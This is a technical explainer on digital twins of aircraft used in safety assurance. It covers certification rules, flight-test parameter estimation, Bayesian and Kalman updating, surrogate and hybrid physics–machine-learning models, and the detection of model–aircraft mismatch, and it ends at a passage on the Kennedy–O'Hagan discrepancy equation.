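# Digital twins for aircraft safety assurance: models updated and checked with flight-test data

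## What is a digital twin of an aircraft, and what is it being asked to do?

A digital twin of an aircraft is a computer model of one particular aircraft that engineers update with measurements from the real one. The model combines equations for the airflow, structure, engines and controls to predict how the aircraft will behave, such as how far the wing will bend in a hard turn or how much lift remains just before a stall. Sensors on the aircraft record what actually happens. Where the measurements differ from the predictions, engineers correct the model, then use it to predict how the aircraft will behave on flights it has not yet made.

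A digital twin could help safety work by filling in some of the gaps left by flight testing, if engineers had good reason to trust it. Test flights are slow and expensive, some are dangerous, and no test programme covers every combination of speed, altitude, weight and weather that an aircraft will meet in service.

Manufacturers have designed aircraft on computers for decades. *Data-Driven Aerospace Engineering* (Brunton, Kutz and colleagues, 2020), a review by engineers at the University of Washington and Boeing, describes the Boeing 777 as the first aircraft designed entirely through simulation, with no physical mock-up. A digital twin goes further than such a design model because it is repeatedly updated with data from the real aircraft.

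### What separates a twin from a simulation

The name "digital twin" emerged around 2010, when NASA was drawing up technology roadmaps in an effort that John Vickers helped to lead. NASA's engineers wanted a simulation good enough to "mirror the life of its flying twin". Much of the early aviation work concerned maintenance, where the problem was deciding when a given airframe or engine needed attention. Weather forecasters had long used a similar method, called data assimilation, to correct their numerical models with each new batch of observations.

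*The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter of a committee report from the US National Academies, gives what is now a standard definition. It defines a digital twin as a virtual construct that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system, continually takes in data from its physical counterpart, can make predictions, and informs decisions. Willcox, Chung and colleagues presented the committee's work in December 2023 in *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins*. The committee took most of the wording from a 2020 definition by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, an engineering society, and made two additions that matter here. It required a twin to be able to predict beyond the available data. It also made two-way interaction central, meaning that the model takes in measurements from the aircraft and its results are used to change the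 aircraft, its operation or the way engineers measure it.

Brunton and colleagues similarly define a twin as a virtual representation of a specific instance of a physical system that stays synchronised with it throughout its operational life, but they put more weight on the breadth of the model. Air loads bend a wing, the bent wing changes the airflow, and the control system reacts to both, so good separate models of each part may still describe the whole aircraft poorly.

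They also write down the general form of the physics:

u_t = N(u, u_x, u_xx, …, x, t; β)

Here u is the state of the system (the air pressure and velocity at every point around a wing, for instance), the subscripts stand for rates of change in time and space, N is the physical law that drives the change, and β is a list of parameters such as stiffnesses. An ordinary simulation fixes N and β at the start. With a twin, engineers use measurements to re-estimate u and β as the aircraft flies and ages, and they sometimes find that N lacks a term.

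How automatic does the exchange have to be? Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted the research literature by the degree to which the model and the physical object are integrated, and the classification has stuck:

| | Data from the object to the model | Results from the model to the object |
|---|---|---|
| Digital model | By hand | By hand |
| Digital shadow | Automatic | By hand |
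| Digital twin | Automatic | Automatic |

If an engineer types last week's strain readings into a wing simulation, the simulation is a digital model. If the readings arrive automatically and the engineer only looks at the result, it is a digital shadow. In a full digital twin, data also flows automatically from the simulation back to the aircraft. Using this strict definition, Kritzinger and colleagues found more published work on models and shadows than on full twins.

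The strict test suits a factory better than a flight-test programme. In flight testing, people decide what the aircraft does next, and an engineer who cancels tomorrow's manoeuvre because of the model's forecast has closed the loop as effectively as a data link would. The National Academies committee allows a human to make the decision with the model's support, and allows the update to come after the flight instead of during it. For safety purposes, then, a digital twin is a model of a particular aircraft that is kept up to date with measured data. Whether the model's output affects the aircraft automatically or through a person's decision matters less.

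Everyday usage is looser than either definition. Kritzinger and colleagues found that even researchers had no common understanding of the term, and several experts who briefed the committee said the same. Marketing departments use it more loosely still, for almost any computer model of a product.

### How regulators judge an aircraft safe today

A new aircraft type may not enter service until a regulator has issued a type certificate, a finding that the design meets the safety and environmental rules. The regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. EASA's *Aircraft certification* divides the process into four steps. First, the manufacturer presents the project, and the rules in force on the date of application become the "certification basis". The manufacturer then proposes a programme for showing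 compliance with each requirement. The third step, demonstrating compliance, is the longest. Finally, EASA issues the certificate if the evidence satisfies it. For large aircraft, EASA sets a period of five years for the whole project, which can be extended.

In the third step, analysis and simulation already count as evidence alongside flight tests and ground tests, such as firing birds at the structure or loading it repeatedly to check for fatigue. Engineers call using a model in place of physical tests "certification by analysis". How far a model may replace those tests depends on the rule and on the evidence behind the model.

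The US rule, which ARSA's *Regulatory Compliance Training* (2025) reprints for the aircraft repair trade, requires a manufacturer to do three things before official flight tests begin: show that the aircraft meets the structural requirements, finish the necessary ground inspections and tests, and give the FAA a flight-test report. The manufacturer must also show that the aircraft conforms to the type design. Conformity matters for twins because a certificate covers every aircraft of a type, while a twin models only one, so what engineers learn from a test aircraft's twin helps with certification only to the extent that the other aircraft resemble it. Under eCFR's *Inspection and tests*, the current US rule text, every applicant must also allow the FAA to make any flight or ground test it needs to determine compliance, so a manufacturer cannot offer a model and decline to fly.

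Long before the official tests, the manufacturer's own pilots open up the flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes, loads and attitudes in which the aircraft may fly. They start near the middle, where margins are wide, and work outwards in small steps. Each planned condition and manoeuvre at which they take measurements is called a test point. After the crew flies a test point, engineers compare the result with the prediction, and if the two agree well enough, the next flight goes slightly faster, slower or heavier. Flight testing has therefore always involved comparing a model with the aircraft, and the digital twin adds a systematic way of using each comparison to update the model.

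The rules for aircraft systems require a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and not to result from any single failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on ways to comply, defines both terms. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would cause two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. An extremely improbable condition is one that is not expected to occur during the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type. The FAA puts this at an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, or one in a billion.

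A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, would log 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9 per cent chance of occurring at least once in that time.

The number comes from a rough calculation, which the FAA recounts in the same circular. When British regulators were certifying Concorde in the 1960s, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

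Meeting the billion-hour standard is not enough for the FAA if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and the agency generally expects engineering judgement and sound design as well as calculations. The rule applies to aircraft systems, not to the airframe's natural flying qualities, such as how it stalls. A twin that helped engineers understand how a wing stalls would therefore not have to meet the standard directly, but a stall-warning system that relied on the twin would. Whether anyone could demonstrate so small a failure probability for a model that learns from data is a separate and harder question.

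### Verification, validation and two kinds of uncertainty

Engineers make two separate checks before they rely on a model. Verification is the check that the computer program correctly solves the model's equations. Validation is the check of how accurately the model represents the real world, judged by what people intend to use it for. A program might solve the equations for a rigid wing to ten decimal places, and so pass verification, yet fail validation because the real wing bends. (In aircraft testing the same words also describe checks on the product. Brunton and colleagues write of verifying that an aircraft delivers its promised functions and performance, and of validating that it meets government regulations.)

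A model may be excellent for predicting fuel burn in cruise and worthless near a stall, so engineers cannot validate it once for every intended use. They can state its validation domain, the set of conditions in which they have compared it with measurements. The National Academies committee requires a twin to predict beyond the available data. That ability makes a twin appealing but also hard to trust, because validation offers the least support beyond those data. The committee also concluded that checking a twin has to be a continual process, since the aircraft, its sensors and the model all change.

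The remaining uncertainty in a prediction is of two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data, while aleatory uncertainty is inherent variability that more data cannot remove. Suppose a crew measures landing distance, and gusts and pilot technique scatter the results with a standard deviation of 60 metres. After n landings, the epistemic uncertainty in the average is 60/√n metres, which is about 19 metres after ten landings and 6 after a hundred. The scatter itself is aleatory, so the next landing will still differ from the average by 60 metres or so, however many the crew has measured.

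The landing example overstates how much data can help, however, because it assumes that the model has the right form. If the equations omit an effect, repeating the same test will make engineers more confident in a wrong answer. The committee warns that models may contain errors of form that data cannot resolve, and that measurement error is usually unavoidable. The FAA also wants manufacturers to justify the assumptions and data behind any safety analysis. If they cannot validate an assumption on which the result depends, it wants them to build in extra margin or show that the conclusion would hold despite the uncertainty.

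### A 2020 proposal for flight testing

The August 2020 review by Brunton and colleagues makes the most explicit case for putting digital twins at the centre of this process. Its testing section is a forecast, with most of the sentences about twins in the future tense.

A single flight test can produce upwards of 200,000 sensor measurements from instruments such as strain gauges, pressure transducers, thermocouples, accelerometers and video cameras. Some sensors record less than once a second and others upwards of 65,000 times a second. In the past, limited storage meant that engineers recorded only during a test condition, after somebody had called "data on", and lost anything that happened before or after. They can now keep data from the whole flight, but they still examine most of it one test condition at a time, so large amounts go unexamined. In 2020 there was almost no systematic effort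 to learn across flights or aircraft programmes.

Test planning has a similar history. Specialists in each discipline wrote their own requirements. Planners took the critical corners of the performance envelope, added evenly spaced points in between, and looked for the most efficient order in which to test them.

Under the proposal, engineers would use models to choose many of the test conditions. Simulations would first identify the safety-critical conditions, those with thin margins. Engineers would then select further points according to how much each would raise confidence in the model, perhaps with active learning, in which an algorithm picks the measurements likely to be most informative. The plan would have to be flexible enough to change if the model diverged from the aircraft. The next tests would then supply data for a discrepancy model, a second model of what the first gets systematically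 wrong, and the results would go back into the twin. Some of this would happen during the flight, using simplified models that run fast enough to keep up. The purpose of flight testing would shift from "completing as many test conditions as possible" to increasing certainty in the models that make up the twin. Engineers would still test discrete conditions, but they would also analyse everything recorded around them.

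The model used to identify dangerous test points is also the model being tested. If it is wrong about where the margins are thin, the programme may avoid the conditions where it is wrong. Choosing points that test the model as well as the aircraft partly solves this problem. How well this works depends on whether the selection method can identify possible errors in regions where the model predicts comfortable margins.

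The review's flight-testing example is the V-22 Osprey, a military tiltrotor that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. A fatal accident in April 2000, during a fast descent in formation, was caused by vortex ring state. In this condition, a rotorcraft descending quickly at low forward speed cannot fly clear of its own rotor wake, and a tiltrotor typically rolls. In 2001 a review panel called for more testing at high rates of descent and wanted the results used to update the operating limits and the crews' training simulator. Brunton and colleagues suggest that a twin could have been built by combining a model of vortex ring state with the aircraft's own model and flight data, then adding the effects of flying in formation. It would then be "tested, updated, and re-tested" until it converged, meaning that it accurately represented the real aircraft. Flight testing could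 then be limited to the conditions critical for safety or the mission, plus some to confirm the model. They give no threshold for convergence, and they concede that the case study is partly conjecture.

The strongest results in the review come from manufacturing. Boeing fills small gaps between large airframe parts with custom-made shims. From laser scans of 54 aircraft of one type, an algorithm learned where to measure. Using about 3 per cent of the usual points, it predicted at least 97 per cent of the gaps on each of seven shims to within 0.005 inch. The researchers tested it on each aircraft in turn after training it on the other 53. But the algorithm learned from many near-copies of the same joint, whereas flight testing of a new type begins with a single aircraft. The failures that matter most for safety are also so rare in the recordings that, as Brunton and colleagues point out, learning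 algorithms have too few examples to model them.

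## How does flight data correct a physics-based model?

Before a new aircraft type first flies, engineers base its model on physics, wind-tunnel tests and computer simulation. Once the aircraft is flying, they move its controls in planned ways, estimate its aerodynamic properties from the response, and compare those estimates with the original predictions. This process, called parameter estimation, is the main form of calibration in flight testing. Engineers have since begun using machine learning to speed up slow simulations and to model effects that the equations leave out.

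### The model before the first flight

Newton's laws supply the equations of motion. For an aircraft that is pitching but not rolling or turning, the relevant one is

I_y q̇ = q̄ S c C_m

Here q is the pitch rate (how fast the nose is rising or falling), q̇ is the rate at which q changes, and I_y measures how strongly the aircraft's mass resists rotation in pitch. On the right, q̄ is the dynamic pressure (half the air density times the square of the airspeed), S is the wing area and c is the average width of the wing from front to back. The last term, C_m, is the pitching-moment coefficient, a dimensionless number for how strongly the air turns the nose up or down. Close to steady flight, engineers usually approximate it as a sum:

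C_m = C_m0 + C_mα α + C_mq (qc/2V) + C_mδ δ

In this sum, α is the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), V is the airspeed and δ is the deflection of the elevator, the control surface that pitches the aircraft. C_mα is the pitch stiffness. When it is negative, a gust that raises the nose produces a moment that pushes the nose back down. C_mq describes damping, C_mδ describes how strongly the elevator pitches the aircraft, and C_m0 is a constant. Similar equations cover lift, drag, side force, roll and yaw.

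Starting values for the coefficients come from wind tunnels and from computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which solves approximate equations for the airflow. *Aerodynamics and Performance X-Plane Airworthiness Guidelines and Best Practices* (Cumming, Bui and colleagues, 2017) advises engineers working on experimental aircraft at NASA and elsewhere to use several of these sources, attach an uncertainty to each coefficient, and plan from the start to check the coefficients and their uncertainties against flight data. It also recommends checking the computer drawing against the aircraft as built. One drawing in the guidelines had the nose pitched down by 0.36 degrees compared with the reference.

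Predictions can be far off when the aircraft is unusual. *The application of parameter estimation to flight measurements* reports significantly more roll damping than predicted in flights of a short-take-off aircraft that blew jet exhaust through its flaps.

### Estimating the coefficients from a manoeuvre

Engineers can learn almost nothing about these coefficients from steady cruise, because α, q and δ barely change. Pilots therefore disturb the aircraft on purpose. In a doublet, the pilot moves the elevator one way and then equally far the other way. In a 3-2-1-1 input, the pilot holds the elevator on one side for three units of time, then alternates sides for two, one and one. Mixing long and short steps excites a range of frequencies, which helps when engineers do not yet know exactly how fast the aircraft naturally oscillates. Jaiswal, Prakash and Chaturvedi used pulses, doublets and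 3-2-1-1 inputs to gather data from a real Hansa-3 light aircraft.

The inputs must also move the variables independently. If an autopilot always moves the elevator (δ) in proportion to the angle of attack (α), the α and δ terms vary together, and many different pairs of C_mα and C_mδ fit the recording equally well.

The equation-error method applies the equation of motion at each instant. Engineers know the aircraft's mass properties and measure its speed, so they can calculate C_m from q̇ and set it equal to the sum above, with the measured α, q and δ filled in. A 20-second manoeuvre recorded 50 times a second gives 1,000 equations in four unknowns. In matrix form:

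z = Xθ + ν

θ̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀz

Cov(θ̂) = σ² (XᵀX)⁻¹

The vector z holds the 1,000 values of C_m. The matrix X has a column of ones for the constant and one column for the recorded history of each variable. The vector θ holds the four unknown coefficients, and ν holds the errors. The second line is the ordinary least-squares solution. The third line gives the uncertainty of that solution, where σ² is the variance of the errors, and the square roots of its diagonal entries are the standard errors of the four coefficients.

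The method needs q̇, which aircraft seldom measure well, so engineers have to calculate it from a noisy record of q. Morelli (2006), in *Practical Aspects of the Equation-Error Method for Aircraft Parameter Estimation*, tested ways of doing so on random signals resembling aircraft motion. Smoothing the record before differentiating it left errors averaging about 5 per cent. Noise in α biases the estimated coefficients as well as scattering them. With one explanatory variable, noise with a tenth of the signal's variance makes the estimate about 9 per cent too small, which an engineer could mistake for a real loss of stability. Morelli found that smoothing the measurements before estimating the coefficients removed the bias for a simulated F-16, whose true coefficients he knew.

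The output-error method works on the whole response instead. Engineers guess the coefficients, feed the recorded control movements into the equations of motion, and calculate how the aircraft should have moved. They then adjust the coefficients and repeat until the calculated motion matches the recorded motion as closely as possible, which means minimising

J(θ) = ½ Σ [z_i − y_i(θ)]ᵀ R⁻¹ [z_i − y_i(θ)] + (N/2) ln |R|

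Here z_i is now the measured motion at instant i, y_i(θ) is the calculated motion, N is the number of instants and R is the covariance of the sensor noise, so data from a noisy instrument gets less weight than data from a precise one. The method became the widely accepted standard during the 1960s and 1970s. *Application of Parameter Estimation to Aircraft Stability and Control* (Maine and Iliff, 1986), a NASA reference publication, later described it.

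Equation error allows for disturbances such as gusts but treats the measured α, q and δ as exact. Output error allows for sensor noise but assumes that only the controls disturb the aircraft, so it works best in calm air. Equation error also copes well with aircraft that are unstable without their flight computers, because it doesn't require calculating the whole unstable motion from guessed coefficients.

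A third approach, the filter-error method, allows for both kinds of error, but engineers have found it hard to use because the unknowns interact. Grauer and Morelli (2024), in *Aircraft Parameter Estimation Considering Process and Measurement Noise*, simplified it by measuring the sensor noise separately and holding it fixed. They simulated a rolling aircraft 500 times, with random disturbances about twice as strong as the effect of the ailerons. The average estimates of roll damping and aileron power were within 0.3 per cent of the true values, though a single run had a standard error of 5 to 8 per cent. They then applied the method to flight data from the X-56A, a small NASA research aircraft, to estimate errors in its instruments.

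A fitting method cannot distinguish a change in the aircraft from a change in a sensor. Cumming and colleagues compared elevator readings with the position of the pilot's control across three phases of one flight programme. Relative to the first phase, the readings had shifted by 11 per cent in scale and 0.2 degrees in offset in the second phase, and by 7 per cent and 2 degrees in the third. Engineers got different values of C_m0 depending on whether they corrected for these shifts. A twin updated automatically with the uncorrected readings would have shown a change in the aircraft's aerodynamics that had not happened. Cumming and colleagues recommend using both the equation-error and output-error methods, because they respond differently to faults such as a wrongly scaled angle-of-attack sensor, so a disagreement between them can reveal bad data.

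A model can fit flight data well and still have misleading coefficients. In *3D Path-Following Guidance via Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Fixed-Wing Small UAS* (2025), researchers collected 38 minutes of data from a real fixed-wing drone with its stabilising autopilot on, because the drone was too fast to manoeuvre safely without it in the small test area. They fitted the model to 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, in which the pilot flew freely and tried to cover the whole flight envelope. They warn that coefficients fitted in this way may not represent physical quantities. That would matter little in designing an autopilot around the drone's overall response, but more in checking whether the tail was losing effectiveness.

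### Weighing the flight result against the prediction

After a manoeuvre, engineers have two values for each coefficient, one from the original model and one from flight. They combine the two because the model's value reflects what they learned in the wind tunnel, and a single manoeuvre may give a poor estimate. To do this they use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. If the errors in both values follow a normal distribution, the result is an average of the two, with each weighted by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation.

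Take an invented example. The model gives a pitch stiffness C_mα of −0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a manoeuvre gives −0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The precisions are 1/0.10² = 100 and 1/0.05² = 400, so the flight result counts four times as much:

new estimate = (100 × −0.80 + 400 × −0.65) / 500 = −0.68

new standard deviation = 1/√500 ≈ 0.045

The updated model is 15 per cent less stiff in pitch than the original. The natural frequency of the pitching motion varies roughly with the square root of the stiffness, so the nose should oscillate about 8 per cent more slowly. The new stiffness estimate is slightly more certain than the flight result alone because it also uses the original prediction.

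The same calculation has a form that suits repetition:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate)

K = old variance / (old variance + measurement variance)

In the example, K is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8, so the estimate moves four-fifths of the way from −0.80 to −0.65, which gives −0.68. Suppose a second manoeuvre then gives −0.70, again with a standard deviation of 0.05. The old variance is now 0.002, so K falls to 0.44, and the estimate moves to −0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.033.

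To update a whole set of coefficients, engineers add a penalty to the fit for departing from the earlier values, and the penalty is larger for values that were more certain. Morelli shows that updating this way after each manoeuvre gives the same answer as fitting all the manoeuvres together, provided that the noise is similar in each. The coefficients must also be the same in each, because if they changed between two manoeuvres, perhaps because the aircraft was flying much faster in one, the result is a weighted average that may be right for neither.

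The updated estimate depends on the uncertainties assigned to the wind-tunnel and flight values. If the wind-tunnel engineers had overconfidently given the −0.80 a standard deviation of 0.01, the first manoeuvre would have moved the estimate only to −0.794, leaving a real discrepancy almost entirely uncorrected in the twin. The flight result's uncertainty can also be too low. The least-squares formula assumes that the residuals are white noise, meaning that each is unrelated to the one before. In practice they usually drift slowly up and down because the model leaves something out. Morelli gives a correction that widens the standard errors to allow for this, and Cumming and colleagues tell engineers to apply it and to expect the true uncertainty to be larger still.

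*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) estimated an aircraft's coefficients separately from three real flights. The estimates from the second and third flights agreed well, and the researchers could compare a model fitted to the third with a segment of the second that had not been used in the fitting. The residuals did not look like white noise, which pointed to a deficiency in the aerodynamic model. The researchers accepted the model as "good enough" because they were going to train an autopilot on many versions of it with randomly varied coefficients. This is reasonable for making an autopilot robust, but it leaves the deficiency in place, and further updating of the coefficients would not add an effect that the equations omit.

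### Updating at every instant with the Kalman filter

The update can also run many times a second, on the aircraft's motion as well as its coefficients. The Kalman filter, the standard method for this, repeats three steps. It first uses the equations of motion to predict the aircraft's state (its speed, attitude and so on) at the next instant. It then compares the predicted sensor readings with the actual ones. Finally, it corrects the state by a fraction of the difference:

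Predict: x̂⁻ = Φ x̂ + Γ u

Compare: ν = z − C x̂⁻

Correct: x̂ = x̂⁻ + K ν, with K = P Cᵀ (C P Cᵀ + R)⁻¹

Here x̂ is the estimated state and u is the control input. The matrices Φ and Γ turn the current state and input into the next state, and C turns a state into the sensor readings it should produce. P is the uncertainty of the prediction and R is the uncertainty of the sensors. When the state is a single quantity that is measured directly, K reduces to the fraction in the pitch-stiffness example. K is close to one when the sensors are precise and the prediction is poor, so the estimate follows the measurements. Noisier sensors make K smaller and keep the estimate closer to the prediction.

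Engineers can estimate coefficients in flight by treating them as extra state variables. If they assume that a coefficient never changes, the variance of its estimate keeps shrinking and new data has less and less effect on it. In the example above, the hundredth manoeuvre would get a weight of only about 1 per cent. A twin meant to follow an ageing aircraft therefore needs some uncertainty added at each step, so that recent flights can still change the estimate. Engineers have to judge how much to add, because the twin lags behind real changes if they add too little and follows the noise if they add too much.

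Grauer and Morelli caution that filters of this kind were designed to estimate states and can fail to converge when engineers use them to estimate coefficients. They consider these filters generally less accurate than methods that pass through the complete recording several times. Equation error can also produce results during the flight. In *Real-Time Parameter Estimation in the Frequency Domain*, Morelli (2000) developed a version that updates the estimates as the data arrives. A flight-test team can use these quick estimates to decide whether to continue, and the slower multi-pass estimates to update the twin overnight.

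### Surrogates and the fusion of cheap and costly data

A few coefficients are enough to model small disturbances about steady flight. Predicting the pressure over a whole wing close to the speed of sound requires detailed flow simulation. Such methods take several hours for each case and configuration, according to Pedrioli (2023) in *Review of existing literature and identification of digital solutions*. Solving the full flow equations directly for a complete aircraft would take decades. Because a twin has to cover very many cases, engineers run the detailed simulation on a selection of them and fit a surrogate model, a fast approximation, to estimate the rest.

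A surrogate model can closely match the program it imitates and still be wrong about the aircraft. *NeuralFoil* (2025) tested neural networks that imitate XFoil, a program for analysing wing sections, on 395,665 cases kept out of training. It treated XFoil's answers as correct, so the test measures how well the networks copy XFoil but not XFoil's own errors.

*A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model* (Kulkarni, Vemula and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on about 2,300 CFD simulations of a NASA research wing and body at 0.70 to 0.85 times the speed of sound. The network explained more than 99% of the variation in the simulated lift, drag and pitching moment (R² above 0.99). But its predicted pressures differed from wind-tunnel measurements, most of all near the shock wave on the wing.

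They then froze the network and trained a small second network to predict the measured pressures from the first network's internal representation of the flow. They had measurements at nine angles of attack at each of two speeds, and held back two angles at each speed for testing. On those four test conditions, the corrected model's average error was 2.3 to 2.7 per cent of the range of measured pressures, and it was more accurate than simple interpolation between neighbouring measurements in all four. In the hardest case, its R² was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for interpolation.

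All four test conditions lay between angles that the researchers had measured, so the result shows that the correction can work between measured angles, but not how far it works beyond them. The second network also does not separate the causes of the error it corrects. The wind-tunnel wing probably bent under load while the simulated one was rigid, and the turbulence model may have been wrong too. Since the measurements came from a wind tunnel, a flight-test programme would still have to compare the corrected model with the aircraft.

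Combining many cheap results with a few costly ones is called multi-fidelity modelling. Its classic statistical form is co-kriging, which uses Gaussian processes, a method that fits a curve through data and gives an uncertainty band that widens away from it. In its simplest version,

f_high(x) = ρ f_low(x) + d(x)

Here x is the flight condition, f_low is a curve fitted to the low-fidelity results, ρ is a scaling factor and d is a correction fitted to the few points where high-fidelity results exist. If the low-fidelity method gets the shape of the lift curve right but places it too high, a few high-fidelity points are enough to lower it. If it gets the shape wrong, as may happen near a stall, the correction has to supply the shape from very few points. Pedrioli notes that the two sets of results have to be correlated and that the low-fidelity set should be sampled more densely.

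Transfer learning does a similar job with neural networks. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Neural Network for Uncertainty Quantification in Transonic Aerodynamic Loads*, Vaiuso, Immordino and colleagues (2024) trained a network on many results from a simple flow method. They then froze some of its layers, retrained the others on a smaller set of CFD results, and repeated the process with a few results from more detailed CFD. The network predicted the loads on a test wing more accurately than co-kriging did, but all the data came from simulation.

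Studies differ in which data they treat as high-fidelity. Vaiuso and colleagues used CFD as the accurate source that takes more computation. In *LGFNet* (2026), CFD is the approximate source that is easier to obtain, and wind-tunnel measurements are the reference. Near the speed of sound, the measured pressure on the wing section jumped sharply at the shock wave, while CFD smeared the jump into a slope. A smoothly varying correction cannot restore such a jump, so fusion is hardest where the loads change fastest. Flight data can serve as the highest-fidelity source in the same scheme, and a European drone project, for which Pedrioli wrote the literature review, set out to combine a physics-based model, surrogates and flight tests in this way.

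### Adding physics to a learned model

Engineers can also start from the opposite end, with a neural network that learns the aircraft's behaviour from data, and add physics to it. As Brunton and colleagues describe, one way is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = ‖y − φ(x; θ)‖ + λ g(θ)

The first term is the mismatch between the data y and the network's output φ. The second, g, measures how far the network violates a physical law such as the conservation of energy, and λ sets how heavily violations are penalized. The penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out, especially in conditions where it was not applied during training.

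A stricter way is to build the physics into the model's structure. A common form keeps the ordinary equations of motion and adds a learned correction r:

dx/dt = f_physics(x, u) + r(x, u; θ)

Quadrotor researchers use this form often. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) trains a network to make the correction during real flights, which removes the need for precise calibration beforehand. *Dual-Regime Hybrid Aerodynamic Modeling of Winged Blimps With Neural Mixing* (2026) keeps physical models for the blimp's two ways of flying, uses a network only for the transition between them, and fits both parts to measured trials. *Gradient-Enhanced Partitioned Gaussian Processes for Real-Time Quadrotor Dynamics Modeling* (2026) uses a Gaussian process instead of a network, which gives an uncertainty with each prediction, but its training data came from simulation.

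Sparse identification corrects the model without neural networks. Engineers give an algorithm a long list of candidate terms, such as α, α² and αq, and it keeps only the few needed to explain the data. The result is a short equation that an engineer can read. *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (2026) adds physical constraints to this method and compares some of the resulting coefficients with values known from the aircraft's mass distribution. A single fit was unreliable because it chose different terms for different manoeuvres, so the researchers combined many fits. They tested the equations on 100 simulated manoeuvres and no real flights.

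### Physics-only, data-only and hybrid models compared

| | Physics-only | Data-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data needed | Little: enough to calibrate a few coefficients | A lot, covering all the conditions of use | Usually less than data-only |
| Behaviour outside the data | Obeys the laws of motion, but its coefficients may be wrong | Nothing keeps it physically plausible | The physics still holds, but the learned part may go wrong |
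| Ease of explanation | Each coefficient has a physical meaning | Individual weights have no physical meaning | The physics is readable, but the correction may mix several causes |

The case for the hybrids in the table rests partly on general principles. In its summary of earlier quadrotor work, *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* (2026) states that learning the motion directly takes a lot of data, and that a basic physical model helps a learned one to generalise. Results from tests on real fixed-wing flights are more mixed.

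Oddiraju, Penumatsa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Efficient Quantification of Modeling Uncertainties with Differentiable Physics-Informed Machine Learning Architectures*, compared physics-only, data-only and hybrid models on real flights of a radio-controlled aeroplane with a 1.2-metre wingspan. They trained the learned models on 900 samples and tested them on 100 more. The data-only and hybrid models were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the physics-only model. The hybrid took 157 minutes to train, against about 10 seconds for the data-only model. A version of the hybrid that also estimated its own uncertainty did slightly worse than the others, possibly because the physics part predicted the propeller's thrust poorly.

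The samples came from steady climbs, level flight and changes of elevator trim, and the researchers chose them to cover the range of inputs evenly. The test samples therefore resembled the training samples. A plain network does well in that situation, so the comparison did not test the hybrid's main supposed advantage. A fairer test for safety purposes would train the models at moderate angles of attack and compare them near the stall.

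The largest recent result on real aircraft comes from Jarry, Dalmau and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural ODE Approach to Aircraft Flight Dynamics Modelling*. They used onboard recordings from nine Airbus A320s of one airline. Known formulas calculated quantities such as vertical speed, while networks estimated the engine behaviour and the rates at which airspeed and climb angle change. After training on 5,000 flights by five of the aircraft, the researchers tested the model on 500 flights by two others. Given the recorded pilot and autopilot settings, it calculated each flight from just after take-off to just before landing:

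| Average error | Hybrid model | Standard performance model |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude, whole flight | 62 m | 167 m |
| Altitude, descent | 182 m | 560 m |
| Airspeed, whole flight | 1.4 m/s | 2.7 m/s |
| Aircraft mass, whole flight | 65 kg | 155 kg |

The standard model is BADA, which air traffic planners use widely. Jarry and colleagues note that the comparison favours their model, because they trained it on the same airline's data, while BADA describes A320s in general and assumes engines in factory condition. They did not test their model against a physical model recalibrated on the same flights or a neural network without physics, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from combining physics with a neural network. The result does show that a model trained on some aircraft can work for others of the same type. The model covers only climb, descent and speed, and the researchers warn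 that it may behave unrealistically under unusual control inputs or outside its training data.

Lack of data is an obstacle for a new airliner, which doesn't have 5,000 flights to learn from when testing begins. But for small drones, according to *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026), flight data is becoming easier to get than detailed simulations or wind-tunnel measurements, because developers can build and fly prototypes quickly. This helps explain why so much hybrid work uses drones, and why its results transfer poorly to the early testing of a large aircraft.

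As flight tests move step by step beyond the conditions in an aircraft's earlier data, the value of a hybrid model, which adds a learned correction to a physics-based model, depends heavily on how that correction behaves in the new conditions. Engineers can set up a Gaussian process so that its correction fades towards zero away from the data while its uncertainty band widens. The twin then returns to the physics-based prediction, and the wider band warns engineers that the prediction is less certain. An ordinary neural network does not do this by default, and may add a large correction at a speed nobody has flown, with no sign that the number is a guess.

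## How can a twin tell that it no longer matches the aircraft?

No twin reproduces a flight exactly, because sensors are noisy, the air is never quite still and the equations are approximations. Every manoeuvre therefore produces residuals, the measured values minus the predicted ones. Most are harmless, but engineers have to identify any divergence, a mismatch larger than the stated uncertainties can explain, and then find its cause.

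The right response to a mismatch depends on its cause. If the equations leave out an effect, the model needs correcting. If a tail hinge has cracked, correcting the model would hide the damage, because the twin would then match the damaged aircraft and the residuals would vanish. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) points out that engineers make the same comparison to validate a model as to find a fault. During validation they trust the aircraft and doubt the model, and when looking for faults they do the reverse. When testing a new aircraft type, they have reason to doubt both.

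### The discrepancy equation

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed what has become the standard way to allow for an imperfect model:

measurement = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

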